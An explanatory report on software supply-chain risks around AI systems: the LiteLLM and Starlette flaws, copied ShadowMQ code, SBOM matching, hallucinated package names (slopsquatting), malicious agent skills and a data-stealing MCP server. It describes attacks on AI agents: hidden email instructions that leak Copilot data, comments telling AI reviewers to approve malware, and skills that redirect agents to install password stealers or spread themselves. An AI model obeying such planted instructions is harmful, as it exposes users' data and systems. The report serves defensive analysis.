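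The researchers who disclosed the Starlette flaw argue that each component behaved correctly in isolation. Starlette trusted what the web server passed it, and developers of other programs trusted the address Starlette gave them. InfoQ notes that this may be why Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found more than 10,000 other vulnerabilities, missed the flaw. A human expert found it during an audit of vLLM, a popular program for serving models.

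People disagreed about how serious the flaw was. OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026), from the organisation that managed the audit, says that users were slow to update and that the rating "severely understates" the effect on other programs. But many websites sit behind another server that rejects the malformed requests, and the Linux distribution Debian left its oldest listed release unfixed, calling the flaw a minor issue there. A medium score may be fair for an average website but much too low for an exposed gateway that holds many keys.

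| Flaw | Affected versions | Severity | CVE entry published | Added to CISA's catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, reading the key database (CVE-2026-42208) | 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | 9.3 | 8 May | 8 May |
| LiteLLM, running commands with a valid key (CVE-2026-42271) | 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 | 8.7 | 8 May | 8 June |
| Starlette, getting past access checks (CVE-2026-48710) | Before 1.0.1 | 6.5 | 26 May | 2 September |

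On 26 August, Microsoft (2026) described a break-in at a company's LiteLLM gateway. The attackers stole provider keys, copied records from the gateway's database, prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and left themselves a way back in. Microsoft is highly confident that they entered through the exposed gateway. It considers the entry consistent with the LiteLLM and Starlette chain but has not proved that the attackers used it.

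CISA added the Starlette flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities a week later. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists it alongside flaws in LiteLLM and Kestra, a workflow tool that Microsoft says attackers had also broken into. The new LiteLLM flaw affected every version before 1.84.0 (Corgea, 2026), so customers who had moved to 1.83.7 in April had to update again.

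### Matching the list against the catalogue

Suppose the retailer uses LiteLLM 1.82.6 as its gateway and its SBOM includes transitive dependencies. One branch runs from the chatbot to LiteLLM, then to FastAPI, and then to Starlette 0.50.0, a package that nobody at the retailer chose.

Every night, a program compares the SBOM with a database such as OSV, which lists vulnerabilities in open-source software. OSV's entry for the flaw contains the identifier "pkg:pypi/starlette", meaning the package called starlette on PyPI, and an affected range that covers every version before 1.0.1. The SBOM lists the same identifier with version 0.50.0, which falls inside that range, so the program alerts an engineer. It can repeat this check for hundreds of components in seconds, without examining the chatbot itself.

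An SBOM that stopped at LiteLLM would have missed this match. Hamer and colleagues report that SBOMs typically cover one component and lack detail on its transitive dependencies. The gap also affects software outside AI. GCVE's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026) lists many affected Red Hat products, including Satellite, which manages servers.

Suppliers can partly make up for a shallow list. On 29 June, OSV (2026) published a separate entry for the same weakness in LiteLLM, identified as CVE-2026-49468 and fixed in LiteLLM 1.84.0. From that day, a list naming only LiteLLM would also have produced an alert, about a month after Starlette's. VPNCentral's *Critical LiteLLM Flaw Can Allow Authentication Bypass Through Host Header Injection* gives the LiteLLM flaw a score of 9.5, very different from Starlette's. Chainguard, which sells maintained versions of open-source software, goes further in *CGA-65cm-78v7-4rxm*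 by tracking a later Starlette flaw as a component problem inside its LiteLLM package.

Version numbers can also mislead. Debian repaired Starlette by adding the fix to the older versions it already distributed, including 0.46.1. A tool that checks only whether the version is before 1.0.1 would flag the repaired copy as vulnerable. Tools can also miss a vulnerable copy when a program comes with its own Starlette inside a container image, such as a Docker image. OSTIF warns that listing the packages installed on the host machine won't find these copies, so engineers have to inspect the images.

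Even a correct match shows only that the flawed component is present. In the MITRE record for the LiteLLM command flaw, Red Hat lists some packages in OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI models, as affected and a chatbot in another product as unaffected. Red Hat publishes such judgements in VEX, a format for stating whether a vulnerability affects a given product. Without them, an engineer has to investigate each match. Participants in Hamer and colleagues' study compared the output of security tools to a firehose.

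The retailer's engineer would also have received separate alerts, one scored 8.7 and one scored 6.5, and neither would have indicated that the two flaws together scored 10. An SBOM can show that both components are in the same program, but somebody has to discover that the flaws can be combined. CISA's catalogue mentioned the combination in September. An SBOM also doesn't show whether the gateway accepts requests from the internet, which largely determined how urgent the problem was.

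By this report's test, the list would have sped up the response, and here a faster response could have prevented the harm entirely. In April, the alert would have arrived late on a Friday afternoon in London, so the retailer would have needed someone willing to update the gateway that evening or on Saturday. It would have had much more time to fix the other two flaws. Horizon3.ai dates LiteLLM's fix to 8 May, but Clark was already recommending version 1.83.7 on 27 April, and both fixes were out before anyone confirmed the combined attack. A company that checked its list weekly and installed the updates would have been safe from that attack by June.

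Pinning can delay security updates. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* advises companies to confirm that other applications are not keeping LiteLLM at a vulnerable version. If the retailer's agent framework requires exactly LiteLLM 1.82.6, an engineer can't safely update the gateway without changing the framework or waiting for its developers to support a newer version.

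### ShadowMQ and the flaw that developers copied

Matching known vulnerabilities against a bill of materials works only if the flawed code is listed under its own name. In November 2025, the security company Oligo Security reported nearly identical flaws in six inference servers (software that serves models), a pattern it called ShadowMQ.

A large model often runs across several processes or machines that exchange messages. The six servers sent these messages with ZeroMQ, a widely used messaging library, and turned them back into Python objects with pickle, a format that can run code when data is loaded. They also didn't check who had sent the messages. Anyone who could reach the messaging channel over a network could therefore run code on the server and perhaps steal the model or the users' data.

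Oligo had found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and Meta fixed it that October. Oligo then found it in the other five:

| Inference server | Identifier | Position in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Fixed; Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM (open source) | CVE-2025-30165 | Old engine not fixed, but a newer engine without the flaw had become the default |
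| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Fixed |
| SGLang (open source) | None in Oligo's report | Incompletely fixed |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None in Oligo's report | Not fixed |

At least some of the teams copied the mistake from other projects. A comment in SGLang's vulnerable file credits vLLM as the source, and Max Server took the same logic from both vLLM and SGLang. Other teams may have made the mistake independently, since ZeroMQ's Python library made it easy.

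Copying code is normal and often sensible in open-source software, but the copy becomes part of the new program. An SBOM for SGLang would list SGLang and the libraries it installs, including ZeroMQ, but not vLLM, because the copied code runs without vLLM installed. When vLLM's flaw received a CVE, a company using SGLang would have found no match in its SBOM and might have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

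Hashes don't reliably identify copied code, because developers usually change a few lines to make it fit. Developers could record by hand where a file came from, as SGLang's did in a comment crediting vLLM, but few would do so for every function they copy.

Searching the source code for the dangerous pattern is more promising. The security firm X41 D-Sec did this for the Starlette flaw, publishing search rules that find risky uses of the reported address in any Python program. Similar rules could flag any server that loads pickled messages from a network, regardless of its name or where its developers got the code. The retailer could run such a search on open-source servers, but for a commercial product it would usually have to rely on the vendor.

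Copied code also does not automatically receive later fixes to the original. Some participants in Hamer and colleagues' meeting mentioned copying existing code and updating it locally instead of waiting for a patch. This gives an agency control over a program that its maker no longer maintains, but somebody has to notice every fix and apply it by hand.

### Can a model's behaviour have a CVE?

Software around AI models can receive CVEs like any other software, as LiteLLM, Starlette and four of the six inference servers did. Flaws in a model's behaviour can sometimes receive them too. The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

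An early example is CVE-2019-20634, a flaw in Proofpoint's email filter, which put its model's scores in message headers. Researchers used the scores to train a copy of the model, which helped them work out what kind of message would get past the real filter. In 2025, Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot might follow them and leak the company's data.

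Both identifiers belong to a product in which the model's behaviour caused a security problem. The case for a CVE is much weaker if a user only persuades a chatbot to write something that its maker forbids, because this does not necessarily put anyone's data or systems at risk. Many large software companies assign CVEs for their own products, so the supplier often decides whether a problem receives one.

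Models also fit the catalogue's format badly. Starlette's entry works because every version before 1.0.1 has the flaw and later ones don't. A model might follow hidden instructions in 8% of attempts, and further training might reduce that to 1%, so no version is clearly fixed. A company that uses a commercial model over the internet may not know when the supplier changes it. Copilot's customers had nothing to update because Microsoft made the repair on its own servers.

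A backdoor in a model's weights would be a better candidate for a catalogue entry. The catalogue already lists the backdoor planted in the compression tool xz Utils in 2024, and a tampered release of a well-known model might qualify too. But an entry for the base model would not automatically match the thousands of fine-tuned models published under other names. The retailer would find the match only if its AIBOM recorded which base model its chatbot came from.

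## Coding assistants that choose dependencies

Although nobody at the retailer chose Starlette, somebody did choose LiteLLM, and AI tools now make many such choices. A coding assistant suggests code for a developer to accept or reject, while a coding agent edits files, runs commands and installs libraries by itself until the task is done. An engineer at the retailer who asks an agent for a returns page may check that the page works but not which libraries the agent installed.

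Installing a library can run its code immediately, so a bad choice can do harm before anyone reviews the change. Developers never checked packages very carefully, but Bagmar and Saraf (2026) argue in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that a brief look before pressing Enter protected them, because they might notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar address. Often nobody takes that look when an agent installs the package.

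### What agents install

The security company Bloom Security counted the packages that AI agents installed at dozens of organisations. Agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and nearly 350 on a developer's machine, according to Adebayo (2026) in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*. These figures exclude the other libraries that each package brings with it.

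Most of these packages probably never become part of a product. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by agents and found that only 1.3% added a new dependency. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) counted roughly 24,000 dependency additions in 33,596 agent pull requests from the same collection. These results are hard to reconcile, so the two teams presumably counted differently.

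Singla and colleagues also found that when agents added or updated a library, they picked a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, against 1.64% for people. A safe version was available in about 87% of the agents' cases. Overall, agents introduced vulnerable versions 98 more times than they fixed them, while people fixed them 1,316 more times than they introduced them.

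That last comparison is probably unfair to the agents. The human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes, while the agents' averaged fewer than two, so many of the human pull requests may have been bulk updates meant to replace old versions.

How much human review these changes get seems to vary a lot. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found review records for 5.4% of the pull requests by OpenAI's Codex and 51.2% of those by GitHub's Copilot, though pull requests without a record may still have been reviewed.

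### Libraries that do not exist

A language model generates plausible text, so it sometimes recommends a library that has a sensible name but doesn't exist. Normally the installer reports an error and the developer loses little time. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm. If an attacker has registered the recommended name, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs.

Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The attacker registers the exact name that the tool recommends, whereas the look-alike names on Hugging Face rely on the victim confusing two names.

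The main study of the problem is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, using questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. They then checked every package the models named against the full lists of packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

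The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those packages did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 distinct names.

An attacker can use an invented name only if a model later gives it to someone else. To test this, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Real users word their questions differently, so names probably recur less often in practice. Most names came from only one model.

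Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two open models. They added the names of relevant real packages to the prompt, asked the model to check its own suggestions and try again, and fine-tuned the model on answers that contained only real packages.

| Remedy | Invented names, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Invented names, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Real packages added to the prompt | 12.2% | 13.4% |
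| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. A company is unlikely to accept a coding assistant that solves half as many problems to avoid errors that an installer usually catches.

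### Newer models, and agents that can look names up

The 19.7% figure is an average over old models, most of them open, but it still circulates. Churchill (2026) used it this August for the headline *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. DeepSeek, the only open model, was in the middle of the group at 4.8%, so the earlier gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least among the strongest models.

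The newer models improved little, if at all, on the best commercial models of 2024. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was already 3.59% in the earlier study. Churilov removed errors that had inflated his first results by about a fifth or more, such as counting the correct import name of a real library as an invented package. If the 2024 figures contain similar errors, this comparison makes the newer models look better than it should.

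All five models invented 104 names in common. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models, although the registries' rules block some of the names. Smaller models invent packages much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model invented 44.8% of the Rust packages it named.

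The models Churilov tested answered from memory, whereas an agent can check the registry first. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two current agents on 60 tasks that called for a library without naming one. One agent was Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and the other was OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Opus specified a version older than the latest release in 29% of runs, and DeepSeek did so in 39%.

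The agents did well where the usual installation command looks up the newest version for them. Neither wrote an outdated version in any Python or JavaScript run. For Java, Opus consulted the registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in only 14. For add-ons to GitHub's build pipelines, which have no such command, both agents wrote an outdated version from memory every time. (An outdated version is not necessarily a vulnerable one, and some of the choices were deliberate, for example to suit an old version of Java.)

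Sharma and colleagues do not report how often models invent package names, and they built their tasks around the most downloaded packages, which models are least likely to get wrong. Looking up names in the package registry should catch most invented names that nobody has registered, but it does not help once someone has registered the name.

In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) checked four package names that a paper had given as examples of invented ones, and all four existed on PyPI. One was "tabula", which a model might recommend for extracting tables from PDF files, although the right library is tabula-py. Tabula formats text tables, and its author last updated it in 2012. It seems harmless, but an agent that only checked whether the package exists would have installed the wrong one.

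### What happened to invented names

Researchers were the first to show that people install packages whose names coding assistants invented. The security company Aikido reports that the researcher Bar Lanyado registered one such name, which sounded like an official Hugging Face tool. His harmless package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba copied the installation command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

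In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido found that the name of a nonexistent package, "react-codeshift", had spread without anyone planting it. Models had apparently merged the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026) traces the name to one batch of agent instructions that an AI wrote and no person reviewed. Developers copied the project containing those instructions, and the name ended up in 237 repositories. Agents were still trying to install the package every day when Eriksen registered the name to keep attackers from using it.

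Attackers have used the method too, although the evidence is thinner. Churchill describes a near miss at the software company Softjourn, where a coding agent recommended a package name it had made up, and an attacker had already registered a malicious package under that name. Softjourn requires its engineers to check every AI recommendation by hand, and the engineer did not install the package after finding that its repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads.

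Models also recommend another malicious package, unused-imports, in place of eslint-plugin-unused-imports. According to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026), it still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, after npm had placed it under a security hold. Some of those downloads may come from people, who can also easily leave off the prefix.

Loupia (2026) describes the largest reported case in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*. In August, attackers published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. The packages installed a program for controlling the victim's computer and another for stealing data. This case is also the least certain, because the packages' names resembled the kind that models invent, which is weaker evidence than a record of a model inventing them.

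Churilov has the best data on how often anyone registers these names, thanks partly to an accident. He meant to show his list of shared names only to PyPI's security staff and the security company Socket, but it was public from 30 April to 7 November 2026. This let him compare published names with unpublished ones:

| | Names | Registered within about six months |
|---|---|---|
| Published by accident | 104 | 1 (1.0%) |
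| Never published | 2,178 | 24 (1.1%) |

Publication made no visible difference, but the groups were too small to reliably detect anything less than a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. At least one of the 25 packages carried malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others. He also found at least 23 names that the models still suggested after the registries had removed malware published under them.

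Attackers register package names that coding assistants invent, but not yet in great numbers. Compromising a popular library reaches far more people than waiting for an assistant to suggest the same invented name again.

### AI that disguises malware, and AI that finds it

*Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, published by Amazon's cloud company AWS in July 2026 and revised in August, reports that malicious packages have become harder to recognise. Many used to be recognisable by their broken English, thin documentation or code copied from earlier malware. Attackers can now use generative AI to surround a backdoor with thousands of lines of tidy, well-commented code, convincing documentation and a plausible history of changes by invented contributors. They can also make each copy different, which defeats scanners that search for known code.

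The same report describes other changes that do not depend on AI. Some attackers split one piece of malware across several packages that each look harmless. Others publish a library that fetches part of its behaviour from a server they control, so they can make every installed copy malicious later without releasing a new version.

AWS also warns that attackers are writing malware "for AI reviewers to approve". A comment or documentation file can contain instructions for an AI reviewer to skip a file or mark it as safe. AWS expects this to become more common but gives no specific cases or figures, so it is hard to tell how often the trick has worked.

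AI also helps defenders. In October 2025, AWS researchers used a new detection rule and AI to search npm for suspicious patterns. Within two weeks, they had flagged thousands of packages linked to a scheme that rewards open-source developers in cryptocurrency. Models such as Claude Mythos also find large numbers of accidental flaws.

Tools that detect malicious packages have had good but mixed results in tests. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compares tools with and without language models. The pair of tools it recommends for users who can't pay for a language model reached an F1 score of 95.15%. Another pair, which raised an alarm only when both tools agreed, reached 93.04%, and 97.39% of its alarms were correct. A larger share of alarms would be false in a real registry, where malicious packages are much rarer than in the test.

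Using a language model did not guarantee better detection of malicious packages. SocketAI, which has a model criticise its own judgement over three rounds, took 57 times as long as GuardDog, a conventional scanner. Its recall was 49 percentage points below that of a single model call given relevant expert knowledge. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) notes that earlier studies of such models often found many false alarms. An AI reviewer therefore seems most useful alongside other scanners, particularly if attackers start writing code to evade it.

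### Checks before the installation

Bagmar and Saraf tested coding agents on projects whose setup instructions pointed to a wrong package, a vulnerable version or an untrusted source. The agents corrected obvious misspellings almost every time, but they often missed more plausible wrong names and nearly always installed from untrusted sources. Yet the same models recognised these problems when asked about them. Adding security prompts helped only a little, improving only the kind of check the prompts mentioned.

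The surrounding program mattered as much as the model. In one scenario, the same model caught the attack in all 10 runs in one program but in only 9 of 30 in another. Bagmar and Saraf got better results by automatically checking names, sources and versions before each installation. This check caught 10 of their 11 attacks, according to Sharma and colleagues.

Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, blocks any dependency that does not exist or is out of date, and gives the agent the latest version instead. YUL corrected 93% of outdated choices by Opus and 96% by DeepSeek. DeepSeek sometimes treated the tool's message as a possible attack because it mentioned releases newer than the model's training data.

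Requiring the latest release conflicts with a waiting period for new releases. While the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI, YUL would have rejected the safe version 1.106.2 and directed the agent to install the malicious one. A better rule might require the newest release that is at least a few days old, with exceptions for urgent fixes.

Waiting before installing a new release is less reliable against invented package names than against the takeover of a popular library, which somebody usually notices quickly. A week's delay would have blocked the package at Softjourn, but an attacker can register a name and leave it for months, during which few people will install the package and report it.

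A stricter measure is to let the agent install only libraries on a company-approved list, so an invented name fails even if an attacker has registered it. Spracklen and colleagues consider such lists blunt because someone has to keep them up to date, and they warn against using the whole registry as the list because it would include the attacker's package. *PackMonitor* (2026), which proposes blocking invented names while the model is still writing, would have the same weakness if it relied on the registry alone.

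A person can also approve each new dependency. At Twist and Zhang's rate of 1.3%, they would review about one pull request in 77, which is manageable. But if a developer had to approve every installation on their machine, Bloom's rate of 350 a month would mean about 16 requests each working day, and the developer would probably soon approve them without reading. It seems more sensible to let agents experiment on an isolated machine without passwords or keys, and to ask a person only when a library is about to enter the product.

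Some companies also stop packages from running scripts during installation. This blocks a common kind of malware, but not the packages in the August campaign, which ran when a program first imported them.

### Comparing this week's list with last week's

Suppose the retailer's agent adds an attacker's package to the returns page. The engineers could have prevented this by requiring the agent to ask before installing anything not on the last approved SBOM. If the pipeline instead checks the page's packages against the SBOM only when it publishes the page, customers are safe, but the malware has already run on the engineer's computer.

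Even without such a rule, the SBOM could reveal the package before anyone else reported it, because an invented library appears as a new line. It could not do this for LiteLLM, since a bad release looks like a routine update. An engineer comparing this week's SBOM with last week's might see a name that nobody recognised, look it up and find a project a few days old, as at Softjourn. But somebody would have to read the comparison, and an older package with good AI-written documentation might not look suspicious.

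Once someone has reported the package, the list would speed up the response, because the nightly check against OSV covers malicious packages as well as vulnerabilities.

None of this would have found react-codeshift in the 237 repositories. The name was in instructions for agents, and an ordinary SBOM lists a package only after a project includes it.

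## Malicious add-ons for AI agents

Developers now share instructions for AI agents much as they share software libraries, and attackers have started publishing malicious ones. A retailer's chatbot that needs such add-ons to look up orders or start refunds could give their makers access to customers' data.

### What a skill and an MCP server can reach

An agent skill is a folder built around a text file that explains, in ordinary language, how to do a task and when to use the skill. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent loads a skill's full text only when the skill's description seems useful for the current task. For example, if a customer asks for a refund, a customer service chatbot finds the refund skill, reads the instructions and follows them.

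An MCP server offers an agent tools, such as one for sending email, with a text description of each. The agent relies on these descriptions to choose a tool and use it.

Both kinds of add-on usually get broad access. A skill works through the agent, so it can use any files, passwords and logged-in accounts the agent can. An MCP server for email handles every message the agent sends.

A skill is a new kind of component because part of it is plain language that the agent acts on. A code scanner can look for a script that reads saved passwords, but an instruction to email a shop's order list to an outside address contains no code. The instruction may also be harmless, if the address belongs to the shop's accountants, so a reviewer has to know what the skill is for to judge it.

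### ClawHub's first weeks

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that became very popular soon after its release in January 2026. Its users get add-ons, called skills, from ClawHub, a public marketplace. At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by Antiy CERT, part of a Chinese antivirus company. The first malicious skill Antiy found dates from 27 January. Four days later, seven attackers began publishing in bulk, with 386 malicious skills.

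On 1 February, the security company Koi (2026) said it had checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and connections to Google's office software, and later as security scanners.

Most of these malicious skills had instructions that falsely listed another program as a requirement. That program was malware that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to paid AI services. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which compiled malicious skills for testing scanners, found a false requirement of this kind in 607 of 703 skills from ClawHub (86.3%).

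These attacks were mostly ordinary malware that reached people in a new way, and some victims presumably installed the program themselves. A few skills made use of the agent. *MalSkillBench* describes two that redefined the agent's purpose so that, among other things, it treated spreading itself as part of its job.

### Why the counts differ

The number of malicious skills depends heavily on when someone counted and what they included:

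| Source | Date in 2026 | What the source counted | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | All skills on ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | Packages in ClawHub's whole history, including deleted ones | 1,184 |
| Koi | 16 February | Skills found as ClawHub grew to over 10,700 | 824 |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | Latest versions of public skills, judged by ClawHub's automated review | 206 of 67,453 |

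By Koi's first count, about 12% of the marketplace's skills were malicious. The figure of 1,184 cannot be converted to a share by dividing it by the 3,498 skills ClawHub had on 5 February. ClawHub had already deleted most of the malicious skills by then, so the result, about a third, would be too high.

Antiy CERT's total of 1,184 packages is also higher than the one Koi published 11 days later, most likely because it includes packages that ClawHub had deleted before Koi could scan them. It may also count several versions of the same skill. Two of the 12 accounts uploaded 1,067 of the packages, so the total reflects how quickly those two could publish copies.

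By the end of May, the malicious share had fallen to about 0.3%. Deletions and better screening probably explain much of the fall, but the last count also depends on an AI reviewer's judgement, and ClawHub had no complete set of human verdicts to compare it with.

### How ClawHub responded

ClawHub's staff removed malicious skills by hand and added a way to report them. The site automatically hid any skill that three or more users had reported.

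Later in February, ClawHub began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a service that collects results from antivirus engines. VirusTotal compares the skill's hash with known malware, and a language model summarises what the skill does. ClawHub blocks skills flagged as malicious and rescans the others daily. OpenClaw admitted from the start that harmful instructions in plain language "won't trigger a virus signature".

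Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found five malicious skills that still got through and remained available between February and May. Two used the false requirement from the first campaign, and a third hid malware in a file too large for many scanners. The other two made money from the agent's actions. One had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that favoured its operator, and the other, money-radar, gave financial advice that always included the publisher's referral links.

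Since 1 June, every skill has also had a Skill Card, a format from the chip maker NVIDIA. The card lists the skill's publisher, origin, abilities and scan results, much like a bill of materials for a single skill. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies these details and does not rely on the publisher's description.

ClawHub also added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that examines a skill's instructions as well as its code. An AI reviewer called ClawScan then weighs SkillSpector's findings against those of VirusTotal and a conventional code scanner.

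All three scanners flagged the same skill in just 0.69% of cases. VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of the 67,453 skills, and SkillSpector flagged 48.71%. But among the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector only 6.8%. Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different risks, so a marketplace should not rely on only one of them.

That seems right, but the figures don't show which scanner is more accurate. ClawScan received VirusTotal's results before it produced its verdicts, so some agreement between them is expected. ClawScan also labelled 25,504 skills suspicious, which is 38% of the marketplace, and a warning that common doesn't help users much in choosing a skill.

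### Cloned skills that turned malicious

Scanning a skill only when it is published also misses later changes. On 2 July 2026, an attacker copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. Three days later, the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. They were still identical to the originals, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*.

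On 11 July, the attacker added setup instructions that led agents to run a program that steals passwords and access keys. The skills were eighth on the registry's trending list that day. Each skill's main file contained only a normal description of its task. The harmful instructions were in a second document, which the agent was meant to open only when it needed to install Paperclip.

The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks. Defenders evidently watch package registries much more closely than skill registries. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report.

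More than one attacker is publishing malicious skills. Zenity (2026) announced on 6 August that it had found dozens in public registries. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* describes another campaign, also under way since July, that imitates popular skills for Anthropic's coding agent. One of the fakes had passed three security scans and was still on skills.sh.

### What 1.7 million installs measure

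The install counters for the fake Paperclip skills totaled more than 1.7 million by 2 August. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described this total as downloads in its headline. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many victims there were.

The total adds together several skills that people often installed as a set. On 11 July, the trending list showed 7,800 installs for the leading skill and 46,600 for all six. If everyone had installed all six, the total would have been

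7,800 × 6 = 46,800

which is almost exactly what the list showed. If the same pattern held for the rest of July, 1.7 million installs would represent about 283,000 installs of the whole set. That fits the individual counters, several of which were close to 300,000.

Even 283,000 is probably far more than the number of victims. Like the download counts on Hugging Face, it includes automated installs, and it also includes installs made while the skills were still clean, before 11 July. Some users' agents would never have opened the setup document. Attackers can also inflate the numbers, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that they did so on ClawHub to rank above legitimate skills. But the count excludes anyone who got the instructions from a copy in another repository.

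An install count therefore says more about how prominent a skill was than about how many people it harmed.

### The email server that copied every message

In 2025, a developer added malicious code to an MCP server that was already published. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, offers an official MCP server on GitHub. The developer copied its code and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". The Hacker News (2025) reports that version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, introduced a change that secretly sent the developer a copy of every email. If the retailer had used this server for order confirmations, customers would have received the right emails and the chatbot would have received no sign of a problem.

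Koi, which discovered the change, called this the first malicious MCP server found in real use. It stressed that the developer had first published 15 harmless versions, and warned that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. If that date is right, users had little time to develop trust in the package itself and probably trusted it mostly because of Postmark's name.

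Koi estimated the harm from the package's 1,500 weekly downloads. It assumed that 20% were in active use, or 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, or 3,000 to 15,000 in total. Koi calls this a guess. Many downloads of such a new package may well have been automated.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but the copies that people had already installed kept forwarding emails.

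### Parts that arrive after the list

A bill of materials written at release can't list a skill that the agent first loads a week later. It also goes out of date when a skill changes, as the Paperclip copies did. The retailer could reduce this problem by having the chatbot log the name, version and hash of every add-on it loads. An engineer could then see which version was in use when a customer asked for a refund.

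Money-radar shows why even that log would have gaps. Each time an agent used the skill, it first fetched a list of about 60 financial products from the publisher's website. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without editing the skill, so its hash would stay the same and ClawHub's daily scans would keep examining the same file. An MCP server on someone else's computers has the same problem, because the retailer can't hash code it never receives.

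### Listing what an agent may do

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a list of what an agent is allowed to do, alongside the usual list of its parts. For the retailer, it would record that the chatbot can look up orders by itself but needs approval for large refunds. It would also cover the chatbot's tools and credentials, what it remembers, which other agents it works with and which actions it logs. Autonomy is one of the main fields, but the G7 decided not to include it in its own list.

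Dutta and Moharir filled in the list for 13 open-source agents and then made 33 random changes of a kind they call "authority drift", such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. Their program compared the lists before and after, found all 33 changes and identified each type correctly. The test was easy because the program only had to compare two structured files. The program is a useful check before a new version goes live, but it would not detect a change that nobody had declared.

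Dutta and Moharir also checked whether a reviewer could recognise 14 categories of risk from the fields in each kind of list. AgentRiskBOM covered all the applicable risks, compared with 10.5% for an SBOM and 20.9% for an AIBOM. They chose both the risks and AgentRiskBOM's fields, so a high score was likely.

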